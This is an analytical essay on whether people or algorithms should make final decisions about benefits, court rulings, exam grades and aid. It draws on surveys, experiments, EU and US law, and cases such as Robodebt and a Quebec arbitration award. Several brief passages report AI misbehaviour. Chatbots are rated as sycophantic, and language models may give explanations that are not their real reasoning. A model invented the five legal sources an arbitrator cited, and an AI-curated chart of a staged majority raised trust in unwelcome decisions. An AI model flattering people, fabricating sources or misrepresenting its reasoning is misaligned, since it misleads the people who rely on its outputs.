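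Information about accuracy is important because people who read only the words "an algorithm" have to guess how accurate it is. Someone who chooses a doctor over an algorithm because they think the doctor makes fewer mistakes does not have algorithm aversion, even if they are wrong.

Some survey questions include a reason in the answer. One European survey asked people to choose between saying that they were uneasy about computers making decisions about people, even though algorithms might be objective, and saying that they preferred algorithms because they were more objective and treated everyone the same. The 64 percent who chose the first option might have been reporting unease, a preference for humans, or doubts about the reason given in the second. Johnson and Zhang asked more plainly which method was fairer, and called the algorithm a predictive model.

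Using real money makes these experiments more informative, because participants have to live with what they choose and cannot just give the answer that sounds most humane. But it does not explain why studies disagree about whether people prefer a person or an algorithm to decide. Participants risked real earnings in both the token experiment and the slider experiment, yet most chose the algorithm in one, and most of those with a preference chose the person in the other.

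### Evidence about real delegation

Those two experiments bear directly on delegation because a machine's output could take effect without a person deciding the case. They show that people have no fixed objection to letting a machine divide their money, but care how it will do so. The surveys of parents, voters and job applicants measure opinions about delegation, which matter politically but may not predict what people would do. The real decisions in this research involve small sums, and the decisions about jobs, organs and laws are hypothetical.

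The participants in both experiments also had a say in who decided, which defendants and benefit claimants seldom have. Chugunova and Luhan mention evidence that people like a policy more if they helped choose it, so an algorithm that people accept when they have a choice might be less popular if a city imposed it.

An official who delegates a decision to a machine is choosing it for other people, which may provoke more resistance than choosing one for oneself. According to Chugunova and Luhan, a 2018 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl found that people preferred a human for decisions affecting third parties, and punished others who had chosen an algorithm. Ministers who hand benefit decisions to software might face the same reaction, even if many claimants would have chosen the software themselves.

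Chugunova and Luhan also describe a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, where either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Workers who used the terminal thought the lists were fairer, and they worked almost 20 percent more efficiently. This was a real job, but an unfair list does much less harm to a worker than an unfair custody ruling does to a parent.

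A change in behaviour doesn't always show what people think of a machine's fairness. In another cited study, people worked less hard when an automatic system set the target for a bonus, apparently because they expected a lower target.

Studies of advice and mediation are weaker evidence about delegation, because people can ignore an adviser and refuse a mediator's proposal. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. Students who used Bergen and Kraus's system to prepare for a dispute came to trust it about as much as other students trusted a professional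 mediator, but it had no power to impose a settlement.

People may want to keep the power to decide even when giving it up could benefit them. In the trading game with coloured chips, more players preferred the AI that suggested moves than the one that could make moves for them, although only the second showed any sign of increasing the group's gains. The players could take back control at any time, unlike a family that moves down a housing list because of a program's score. Protests against deployed systems tend to come from people in the family's position, who did not choose the system and lost something important to them.

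## The arguments for keeping the last word with people

People's reluctance to let a machine decide does not by itself make it wrong to use one. A family moved down a housing list might object to a program because they think it makes more mistakes than an official would, and they might be wrong about that. A good case for leaving the final choice to people therefore has to hold even if the machine is at least as accurate.

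The law already protects human decisions to some extent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to avoid purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but that a final judicial decision is the person's last chance to challenge it. He thinks people should give up human judges only with informed consent, after careful debate and new legislation.

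Scholars disagree about whether a right to a human decision is worth having. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European version has achieved none of its supporters' aims, from accuracy to dignity, and would rather give people other ways to shape and contest automated decisions.

### The duty to use the better decider

If two ways of deciding benefit claims cost the same and one makes half as many mistakes, a government that chooses the worse one harms people for no good reason. The political philosopher Jason Brennan has argued more generally that taking away people's liberty or property through an incompetent decision is presumptively unjust. By this reasoning, if machines become more competent than officials, governments would have a duty to use them.

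In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgement of what is just. Anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to hand power to the algocrat if it governed better. Some philosophers value democracy because it gives everyone equal power, but Lechterman doubts that this is enough to reject rule by the algocrat, since it would not live among us as a social superior. Others say that people would feel alienated from laws they had not made. He agrees that this would be a loss, but thinks many people might accept it in return for much less injustice.

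Human discretion also has a poor record in some areas. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory rather than binding on judges. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply and almost doubled in some places. By one estimate, a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive six months more. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew.

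Giving in to the public's preference for human judgement can also do harm. Huq mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement under pressure from residents. The city's crews then found defective pipes much less often, so some households presumably waited longer for safe ones.

Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He finds that none supports a general right. He suggests that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which means at least that the system uses sound data and meets the usual industry standards. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor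 Cary Coglianese adds that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He points out that customers who have used eBay's automated system for settling disputes are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

Huq acknowledges that his argument covers only decisions that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past data about, such as welfare and bail. He also thought that machines could not make decisions with an ethical element in the foreseeable future. That limit now seems less certain, because he was writing about the predictive models of 2020, and current language models can discuss ethical questions well.

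Cox (2026) gives a better reason to doubt that the duty covers every decision. *Hardwiring Hercules?* argues that uncertainty about what we ought to do weakens the case for leaving matters to whoever decides better. If an official and a program apply the same benefit rules, an auditor can count their mistakes. If the river authority's board picks Plan B and a program picks Plan C, an auditor can't tell which made a mistake without first choosing between maximin and the Nash rule. The duty to use the better decider is therefore strong when the rules are settled but much weaker when people disagree about what the rules should be.

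### Who answers for the loss

One argument for human decisions is about punishment.

1. Anyone who imposes a loss on other people should face a penalty for doing it carelessly or corruptly.
2. A machine cannot face a penalty.
3. So a person should make the final choice.

A board member who votes for Plan E can lose the next election, and one who takes a bribe from the town can go to prison. The authority could delete a program that chose Plan E, but as far as anyone knows, that wouldn't punish the program.

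The obvious objection is that the official who decides to use the program can answer for it. Engel (2026) points out in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that traffic lights replaced police officers at junctions long ago, and people can still complain to whoever runs the lights. Similarly, according to Legal Futures' *Vos*, guidance in many countries warns judges that they are personally responsible for their decisions, whether or not AI assists them.

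An official who answers for a whole system may not have to answer for any particular case. Suppose a minister introduces a program that decides 100,000 benefit claims and gets 98 percent of them right. The minister can fairly call this a success, but 2,000 claimants have received wrong decisions, and none of them can point to a person who looked at their case and got it wrong. The minister might also blame the company that built the program, and the company might blame the department's records.

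Judges are also hard to punish, so the difficulty of punishing a machine is a weaker reason to keep the last word with people than it seems. American federal judges serve for life, and people generally can't sue them over their rulings. When a judge makes a mistake, the usual remedy is reversal by a higher court. A higher court could also reverse a machine's decision, and a statute could name an official who must answer for the program and compensate the people it harms.

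The argument is stronger for elected bodies, because voters need to know whom to remove. If a program picks Plan E, each board member can tell the farmers that the program was responsible. The farmers can still vote against everyone who supported using it, but they can't find out who would have voted for the plan. According to Engel, German constitutional law allows only officials whose appointment traces back to the elected parliament to exercise state power, and any exception needs an explicit justification.

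### Losers' consent

A government cannot use force against everyone who dislikes its decisions, so it depends on losers' consent. This leads to a second argument:

1. A stable society needs most losers to accept decisions as binding.
2. Losers accept a decision more readily if they could influence it and may be able to reverse it later.
3. They can neither influence nor reverse a machine's decision.
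4. So people should make decisions that create losers.

Engel describes an experiment that partly supports the second premise. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They were willing to pay for more influence over which organisations received the money, and they complied with the tax more when they had that influence.

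However, most participants expected other people to choose organisations that the participants also liked. Engel concludes that participants wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred. If so, a machine that reliably produced popular results might not need to give people any influence. But when the farmers and the town want different plans, at least one side won't get the result it wanted, so that side needs some other reason to accept the decision.

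Lotteries and courts are the main difficulty for this argument. A conscript has no vote on the numbers drawn in a draft lottery, and a mother in a custody case has no vote on the judge's ruling, yet most people accept that both outcomes can be binding. Defenders of human decisions can reply that voters elect the legislature that set up the lottery and the court. A lottery also gives everyone an equal chance, and the mother can present her case and appeal.

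A machine could have most of these advantages if a legislature authorised it, people could appeal against its decisions, and a later legislature could abolish it. The third premise would then be false. Losers seem to need a way to influence the system and get rid of it, which doesn't require a person to decide every case.

People would need to keep the last word in practice as well as on paper. After twenty years of automated decisions, a benefits agency might have no staff left who knew how to assess a claim. A new government could repeal the law that authorized the program, but it would have to keep using the program until it had trained new staff.

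### An experiment in which everyone lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested whether AI could help losers accept a decision. They recruited 181 online workers in the United States to vote on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones. After each vote, the researchers told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

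About half the participants had first given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI, which asked about their lives and their views on work. Separately, about half saw a chart of people who had given interviews. A language model had placed each person on the chart by predicting how much they would support the proposal. Participants who saw the chart had to open three profiles, of people with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. On average, they opened about four profiles and listened for six minutes.

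The table shows the estimated effect of seeing the chart for people who had not given an interview. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the chart |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 |

The effects on understanding and trust were fairly large. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision, the measure closest to losers' consent, was about half as large and less certain (p = 0.06). Participants' support for the proposals hardly changed, so the chart did not work by persuading them that the other side was right.

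Giving an interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had little effect on most other outcomes. It also seemed to weaken the effect of the chart. The chart's estimated effect on trust was only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview, 0.53 lower than among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people reacted worse to losing because they had put more into the process. This is discouraging because people who take part in a real public consultation have usually put effort into it too.

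The experiment is good evidence that hearing from other people can increase trust in an unwelcome decision, at least for a short time, but no one's wages or job depended on the vote. The AI collected and sorted the accounts, and participants understood the decision to be the majority's, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have accepted a decision by the AI.

The results are also a little alarming, because the chart increased trust even though the majority it displayed was artificial. The researchers had chosen the profiles to match the announced result, so supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, while opponents saw one that mostly supported it. A government could use the same method to make people trust a decision that most of them had opposed.

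In a follow-up interview, one participant said that majority support was not a reason for a decision and that nobody had explained whether the policy would be good for business. Another was willing to honour the result but also wanted to be able to protest and write letters. Both comments fit the idea that losers want reasons and a chance to reverse the decision.

### A hearing and true reasons

People who lose may also deserve better treatment whether or not it makes them more obedient.

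1. A person who suffers a loss is owed a hearing and the true reasons for the decision.
2. A machine cannot provide these.
3. So a person should decide.

Eric Posner defended part of the second premise in his April 2026 lecture, which gave three obstacles to replacing judges with AI. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said that AI systems cannot reliably explain their own reasoning, because the plausible legal arguments they produce may not be what led to the decision. He also said that courts belong to a complex institution whose hierarchy and responses to political and social pressure would be hard to reproduce. Finally, he said that AI learns from the "official story" in published opinions, which can differ from how judges really decide.

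The last obstacle undermines the first, because it means human judges don't always give their true reasons either, as the war-crimes experiment suggested. Huq adds that officials often give no reasons at all, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Cox says that judges who are unsure what they ought to do may struggle to explain their decisions too.

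A stated reason can be useful even if it isn't the real motive. Suppose a judge dislikes a father's tattoos and gives custody to the mother, but writes that the father's flat has no bedroom for the child. The father can show that it has one, and a higher court can reverse the decision. The judge would then need another reason that would hold up on appeal, and might not find one. Courts could review a language model's decisions the same way, upholding them only if the stated reasons were true and legally sufficient.

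Machines may eventually have an advantage for people who insist on knowing the real motive behind a decision. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that American law requires agencies to give their true reasons instead of plausible ones they thought of afterwards. He suggests that examining a model's internal workings, or the reasoning it writes out before answering, could give more assurance of this than is possible with human agencies. No one can inspect a judge's brain for a hidden prejudice, though the methods for examining models are still imperfect.

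A hearing also matters because the affected person often knows something the decision-maker does not. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. The case seems to show that everyone should be able to appeal to a human.

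Huq replies that people with bad claims will appeal too, and that reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If everyone appeals, a reviewer might correct 40 of the 50 mistakes but also reverse 95 of the 950 correct refusals. Mistakes would rise from 50 to 105. In practice, not everyone appeals, and Huq expects the people who do to be richer or better informed than those who don't.

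Whether the appeals are worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and better accuracy figures can't replace that judgement. In this example, the appeals prevent 40 wrongful refusals and cause 95 wrongful payments. They do more good than harm if refusing a family that qualifies is at least 2.4 times as bad as paying one that doesn't. Many people would accept that weighting when a refusal could leave a family homeless.

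Huq would rather correct the faulty records, since this would also help people who never appeal. But someone has to discover the faults first, and a refused applicant has a good reason to look. The applicant could explain the problem to a language model, which was not a realistic option in 2020. Some people might prefer this. Huq points out that describing one's failings to a powerful stranger can be humiliating, and that the stranger may take a dislike to the applicant.

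Another argument concerns the kind of evidence a machine uses. Suppose a river authority knows that 90 percent of the farms in a valley take more water than their licences allow. If it fined every farm, nine in ten fines would be correct, but farmers would have no reason to obey the rules, because they would be fined either way. Huq accepts that group statistics are a poor basis for this kind of punishment, although he thinks they can be good enough for predictions. He doesn't think this problem requires a human decision, because the authority could put a water meter on each farm and give the readings to a machine.

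### Who sets the weights

The last of the four arguments is about power.

1. In a distributive decision, the weights on different people's gains and losses help to determine who loses.
2. Whoever sets a machine's objective chooses those weights for every case it decides.
3. That person may be an engineer or a company whom the public did not choose and cannot remove.
4. So accountable people should make the final choice in each case.

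Language models make this problem worse because how they weigh competing interests is hidden. Engel reports a test of four leading models on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. When this meant pulling a lever to redirect a runaway trolley, all four sacrificed the one person more often than human participants did. When it meant letting one patient die to save five others, Claude was very reluctant, but the other three models were not. A hospital that chose one of these models for its price or speed would also be choosing how such dilemmas are answered, possibly without knowing it.

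The best objection is that people who use private discretion hide their weights too, and that published weights are easier to contest. Suppose the river authority uses a program that multiplies the farmers' gains by 1.3, and publishes that number. The town can work out that the program will pick Plan C, that it would have picked Plan E if the weight had been below about 1.17, and that the difference costs the town 7 million a year. It can then argue for a lower weight. If a board member says only that she considered everyone's interests, the town doesn't know what weight she used and so can't argue against it.

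This is a strong objection when the weights are public and the program is simple enough to check. But having many people decide has an advantage. Suppose 200 officials handle a country's benefit claims, and a minister wants them to refuse more claims without changing the law. The minister would have to pressure most of them, and some would refuse or talk to a newspaper. With a program, the minister might need only one engineer to change one number. Outside auditors could catch the change if they were independent and had access to the program.

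The disagreement among the 200 officials is therefore useful as well as unfair. Similar families get different answers, which is the inconsistency defenders of machines complain about, but the disagreement also makes it harder for one person to control all the answers.

Human decisions also slow the state down. Huq gives the example of armed drones, which a government might use more often if no person had to take part in each strike. He notes that the value of this delay depends on what the state is doing. Most people would welcome some delay before a drone strike, but a family waiting for housing would not welcome a delay in getting it.

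A legislature could reduce the danger by setting the weights itself. Caputo points out that when Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and has to be very explicit on major questions. He suggests similar limits on what governments delegate to AI. But a legislature may not know which weights are right, and Cox warns that building a fixed objective into a machine can prevent it from taking that uncertainty into account. A human official can at least notice that a result looks wrong and ask the legislature to reconsider.

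### The human who flips the coin

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025) suggests that people work out the rules, and that machines apply them and send the hard cases back to people. Posner also wants people to decide close cases. In his lecture, he said he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about the result.

In a truly close case, neither answer is better, so a human can't be less accurate than a machine, and Posner's remark doesn't depend on judges being more accurate. But some cases only seem close because the judge has missed something. Suppose judges consider 100 appeals too close to call and get 50 of them right, while a program would get 70 right. If the judges decided these appeals, 20 more people would lose cases they should have won, which is a lot of harm to accept so that people have someone to argue with.

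Someone also has to identify the close cases. If a program does this, it decides every case it doesn't send to a judge. If judges do it, they have to read all the cases, and much of the saving disappears.

The remark makes the most sense for appeals that create new law. Vos similarly says in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary) that people will remain crucial to developing legal principles as society changes. One ruling on whether a Wisconsin passenger can sue over an accident in Nebraska will affect many later passengers. Other judges can dissent, scholars can criticise the reasoning, and the same court can change its mind. People could argue about a language model's ruling too, but the company running the model could replace it with a new version without answering their arguments.

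The remark is less persuasive for ordinary cases that no one will discuss afterwards. Human discretion may also do the most harm in close cases, because the law gives a judge little guidance and dislike of one side can easily decide the outcome. If two patients have the same score on the kidney list, a random draw by a computer gives each an equal chance. If a surgeon chose instead, people could debate the decision, but the debate might well be about whether the surgeon favoured one patient.

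## What a human final decision is worth in practice

The arguments for leaving final decisions to people assume that whoever signs a decision has actually made it. Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to recommend refusals, and a caseworker has to approve each one. The caseworker gets 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and sees only the program's summary of each claim. Approving takes one click, while disagreeing requires filling out a form and talking to a supervisor. The agency would send out nearly the same refusals if no caseworker had to sign them.

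A final decision is formal if a person signs it, and also effective if that person could have decided otherwise and had a fair chance of noticing when they should. A caseworker who reviews a program's output on a claim therefore needs the authority to depart from it, enough time to read the claim, some information that doesn't come from the program, and a duty to give reasons. That duty should apply whether the caseworker follows the output or rejects it, because otherwise agreeing with the program will always be less work.

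*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers plainly that they may override the system and training them on examples that include its known mistakes. It also says that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career, which could easily happen if managers judge staff by the number of cases they close.

An agency can't tell whether its reviewers are effective just by counting overrides. If they change 1 percent of the outputs, the program may be very good or the reviewers may not be reading. A better test is to slip in recommendations that the agency knows are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors. If real mistakes are about as easy to spot, and the program gets 2,000 of 100,000 claims wrong, about 1,600 of those errors will remain after review.

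### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers, and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. An agency can't do much about its staff's opinions of AI, but it can make sure that correcting a suggestion takes no more effort than accepting it.

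Some of the evidence probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no expertise or stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

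This is somewhat reassuring about judges and doctors, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. It is less reassuring about the caseworker with 240 recommendations to approve, who may be an expert but has the same reason to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the general public changed their answers after getting advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The public changed their answers more often, and the adviser's confidence made little difference to them. The cadets responded to the adviser's confidence, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI had no clear effect on them. Changing answers less often isn't always better, since the advice may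 be right. The cadets' attention to confidence is more encouraging, because a reviewer should look harder at an output that the system marks as uncertain.

Reliance on a machine can also change over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people who got direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, adjusted their decisions to a risk tool at first but gradually returned to their old habits (Stevenson, 2018), possibly because they have a lot of authority and experience of their own to rely on. In both cases, a trial of only a few weeks would have given the wrong impression of long-term reliance.

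Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations of a program's output reduce over-reliance on it only under certain conditions, such as when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. A caseworker with two minutes for each claim will not read two pages about how the program assessed it.

If a wrong refusal leads to a scandal, the agency can point to the caseworker who signed it. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish wrote in 2019 that a person in a complex automated system may bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. The caseworker had little control over the refusals but takes the blame that should go to the managers who set the pace of work.

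This weakens the argument that a human decision gives losers someone to hold responsible. The refused family is told who made the decision, but punishing that person wouldn't prevent the next wrong refusal.

### Four government systems

The table compares four systems that governments have used, tested or announced.

| System | Technology | Who decides each case |
|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades, 2020 | Statistical formula | The formula, using teachers' rankings |
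| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Arithmetic on tax records | The program, unless the recipient disproves the debt |
| UK benefit reviews, trial in 2026 | Predictive model | The model helps select claims for review, and staff decide on payments |
| United Arab Emirates services, announced in 2026 | AI agents | The agents, under the announced plan |

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a formula to calculate how many of each grade a school should get, based mostly on the school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment. The formula assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

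If the formula gave a school two A grades in chemistry, the top two students in the ranking got them and the third got a B, even if the teacher had predicted an A. About 39 percent of grades in A-levels, the exams that decide university admission, were lower than the teachers' estimates. Very small classes mostly kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

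After protests, the government withdrew the formula's grades four days after publishing them. Students instead got whichever was higher, their teacher's estimate or the formula's grade. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 25 percent the year before to about 38 percent.

Ministers made the main distributive decision in advance, when they asked for results similar to those of earlier years. Nobody then checked whether any individual student's grade was fair. Adding a reviewer at the end would have been of limited help, because giving the third chemistry student an A would have meant taking one from somebody else or exceeding the school's total. The government chose to let all schools exceed their totals, which moved the shortage to universities, where more students now qualified for popular courses than there were places.

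Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. Its program divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and properly claimed A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. The program would spread the A$26,000 of wages over the whole year, so the person would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government could then demand back much of the A$6,500 in benefits, although the person had reported everything correctly.

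The income average justified asking recipients for payslips, but the Australian government treated it as evidence of a debt and left them to disprove it. In a 2026 opinion article criticising such schemes, former UNESCO official Ramos and former Slovenian minister Stojmenova Duh write that Robodebt pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, found that it was "neither fair nor legal".

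An official with a few payslips and the authority to cancel the debt could have corrected most such mistakes. Officials had done this checking before Robodebt, and removing that work was part of how the scheme saved money. Robodebt is therefore good evidence for effective human review, but we can learn little from it about current AI, because the whole calculation would fit in a spreadsheet.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review. In IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that a member of staff will always decide what happens to a selected claim, which makes the model decision support where payments are concerned.

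Being selected for review is itself a burden. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21 percent of reviews identify an error in payments, so about 79,000 out of 100,000 reviews would put people through an inspection that found nothing wrong. If a good model raised the share of reviews that find errors to 42 percent, the department could find the same 21,000 errors with 50,000 reviews, and only 29,000 people would go through a review that found nothing wrong.

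The remaining burden might fall unfairly. The Lab says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department keeps some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters can't avoid them, which makes it hard for a claimant to argue that the selection was unfair. Staff may also expect to find an error because the model flagged the claim. The department could reduce this risk by mixing in some randomly chosen claims and not telling staff which ones the model had picked. It could also use the random claims to measure how much better than chance the model was.

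The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 it announced that it aims to run half of its government services on agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) within two years. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the AI is supposed to analyse, decide and execute without human intervention, and the government will evaluate ministries partly by how fast they adopt it. They call the plan reckless and give the hypothetical example of a migrant worker who loses legal residence because the system can't read an employer's paperwork.

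It is too early to judge the plan's results, and "half of services" could mean very different things. Renewing a driving licence rarely takes anything from anyone else, and many people would be glad to do it without waiting for an official. The plan will be much riskier if the automated half includes decisions such as who gets public housing, where giving a home to one applicant means denying it to another. Evaluating ministries by speed also gives them a reason to remove human checks, even useful ones.

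### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to avoid purely automated decisions, except when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

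Under European regulators' guidance, an agency can't avoid the article just by having somebody click "approve". The human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit-rating company. Schufa argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

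The EU's AI Act sets additional rules for high-risk uses, many of which it lists in Annex III. According to the European Commission, high-risk systems include those used to score exams or prepare court rulings, and some that control access to essential public services. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. The Act also says that overseers need competence, training and authority, but it doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each case.

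These rules for Annex III do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act has a separate transitional rule for older systems that public authorities use. Its original deadline was August 2030, a date that also appears on FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). (FPF is the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.)

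The Act also might not cover a program like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, including processing by such software.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the leading US case on benefits, the Supreme Court held that the government must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. Recipients can present their own evidence and challenge the evidence against them, and an impartial decision-maker must give reasons based on the evidence presented there. This comes close to requiring an effective decision, but the Court did not consider whether software could ever be an impartial decision-maker.

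Goldberg v. Kelly concerned people who already received benefits, so it offers less protection to an applicant waiting for aid that may run out. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the government could end disability benefits without a full hearing first. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, how much another safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

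*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, argues that agencies often follow these rules in form but not in substance. They send a notice, but the reason it gives is a code that nobody can dispute. In Michigan, an audit found that 93 percent of one system's fraud accusations against unemployed people were wrong. The article adds that Colorado had guaranteed notice, an explanation and human review for some automated decisions, but greatly weakened its law in 2026 after the federal government joined a lawsuit against it.

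### The arbitrator who cited cases that did not exist

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court had to decide whether the person who signed a decision had really made it, a question courts rarely face. A care centre had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period before its first client arrived. The parties' agreement required written notice of disagreement within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the authority's final refusal to pay. The arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 after a half-day hearing.

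The award cited one article, three court rulings and one earlier arbitral award in support of its legal reasoning. The judge, Martin Sheehan, concluded that all five were fictitious. The arbitrator had apparently used a language model without checking its output.

Sheehan set the award aside because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen a particular person to decide, unlike parties who agree to an AI arbitrator, and that person had delegated his authority to a machine. Sheehan could not have set the award aside just for being wrong, since Quebec law doesn't let courts review the merits of an arbitration. The dismissal may have been right, because a higher court had upheld a similar notice requirement in another case. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

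His main reasons were the parties' right to choose their arbitrator, the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations, public confidence, and the value of writing. An earlier Quebec ruling had noted that judges often realize their first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. On this view, having to give reasons improves the decision as well as informing the loser. An arbitrator who had looked for the five sources and not found them might have changed his mind.

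The evidence for delegation was less complete than the ruling suggests. Fictitious citations show that nobody checked them, but not that the result came from a language model. The arbitrator could have decided against the care centre after the hearing and then asked a language model to write the award. Sheehan's point about writing would still apply, but the arbitrator would have delegated only part of the decision.

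The ruling still allows decision-makers to use AI for help with research, translation and citations, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. Sheehan also said that a court might uphold an award if the AI had played a small part or affected only a minor issue. He distinguished some Canadian immigration cases in which officers had used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' information. Courts upheld those decisions because the evidence showed that the officers had made them.

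According to legal commentary on Mondaq, the general rule against passing on delegated power applies to discretionary decisions, not purely administrative work. A statute can override the rule if it gives the new decision-maker proper criteria to follow. A legislature could therefore probably let a program calculate child support from a fixed formula, but it would have a weaker legal basis for telling a program to divide property "equitably" without further criteria.

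The arbitrator was not in a moral crumple zone, because he had only one case and a month to write the award, and he could have looked up five references in an hour. He was easy to catch because the model invented its sources. An arbitrator who signs an AI draft unread has delegated just as much if every citation is real, but the losing side will probably never find out. Requiring arbitrators to record their provisional view before they see a draft would help, although a dishonest one could write it afterwards.

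### A queue that never rejects anyone

Some designs try to limit the harm from a machine's mistakes by dividing the work between the machine and a person. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes one for humanitarian aid, where donors' budgets have fallen sharply. The machine ranks households and suggests help for each. A person sets the weights, can veto any suggestion and can ask why the machine made it. The design's central rule is that the machine may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone on its own.

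The rule that a machine may only recommend help is a sensible response to automation bias, because a reviewer who approves every recommendation won't sign any wrongful refusals. It also focuses human attention on the most harmful mistakes, which are common. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53 percent of those it was meant to reach. The other methods then available to the government would have missed even more.

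But a queue helps everyone in it only if the money lasts to the end. Nowak tested the system on 400,000 imaginary households, of which 272,508 could not meet their basic needs. With a budget of $12 million, it funded 109,650 of them. The other 162,858 got nothing, even though the system had not rejected any of them.

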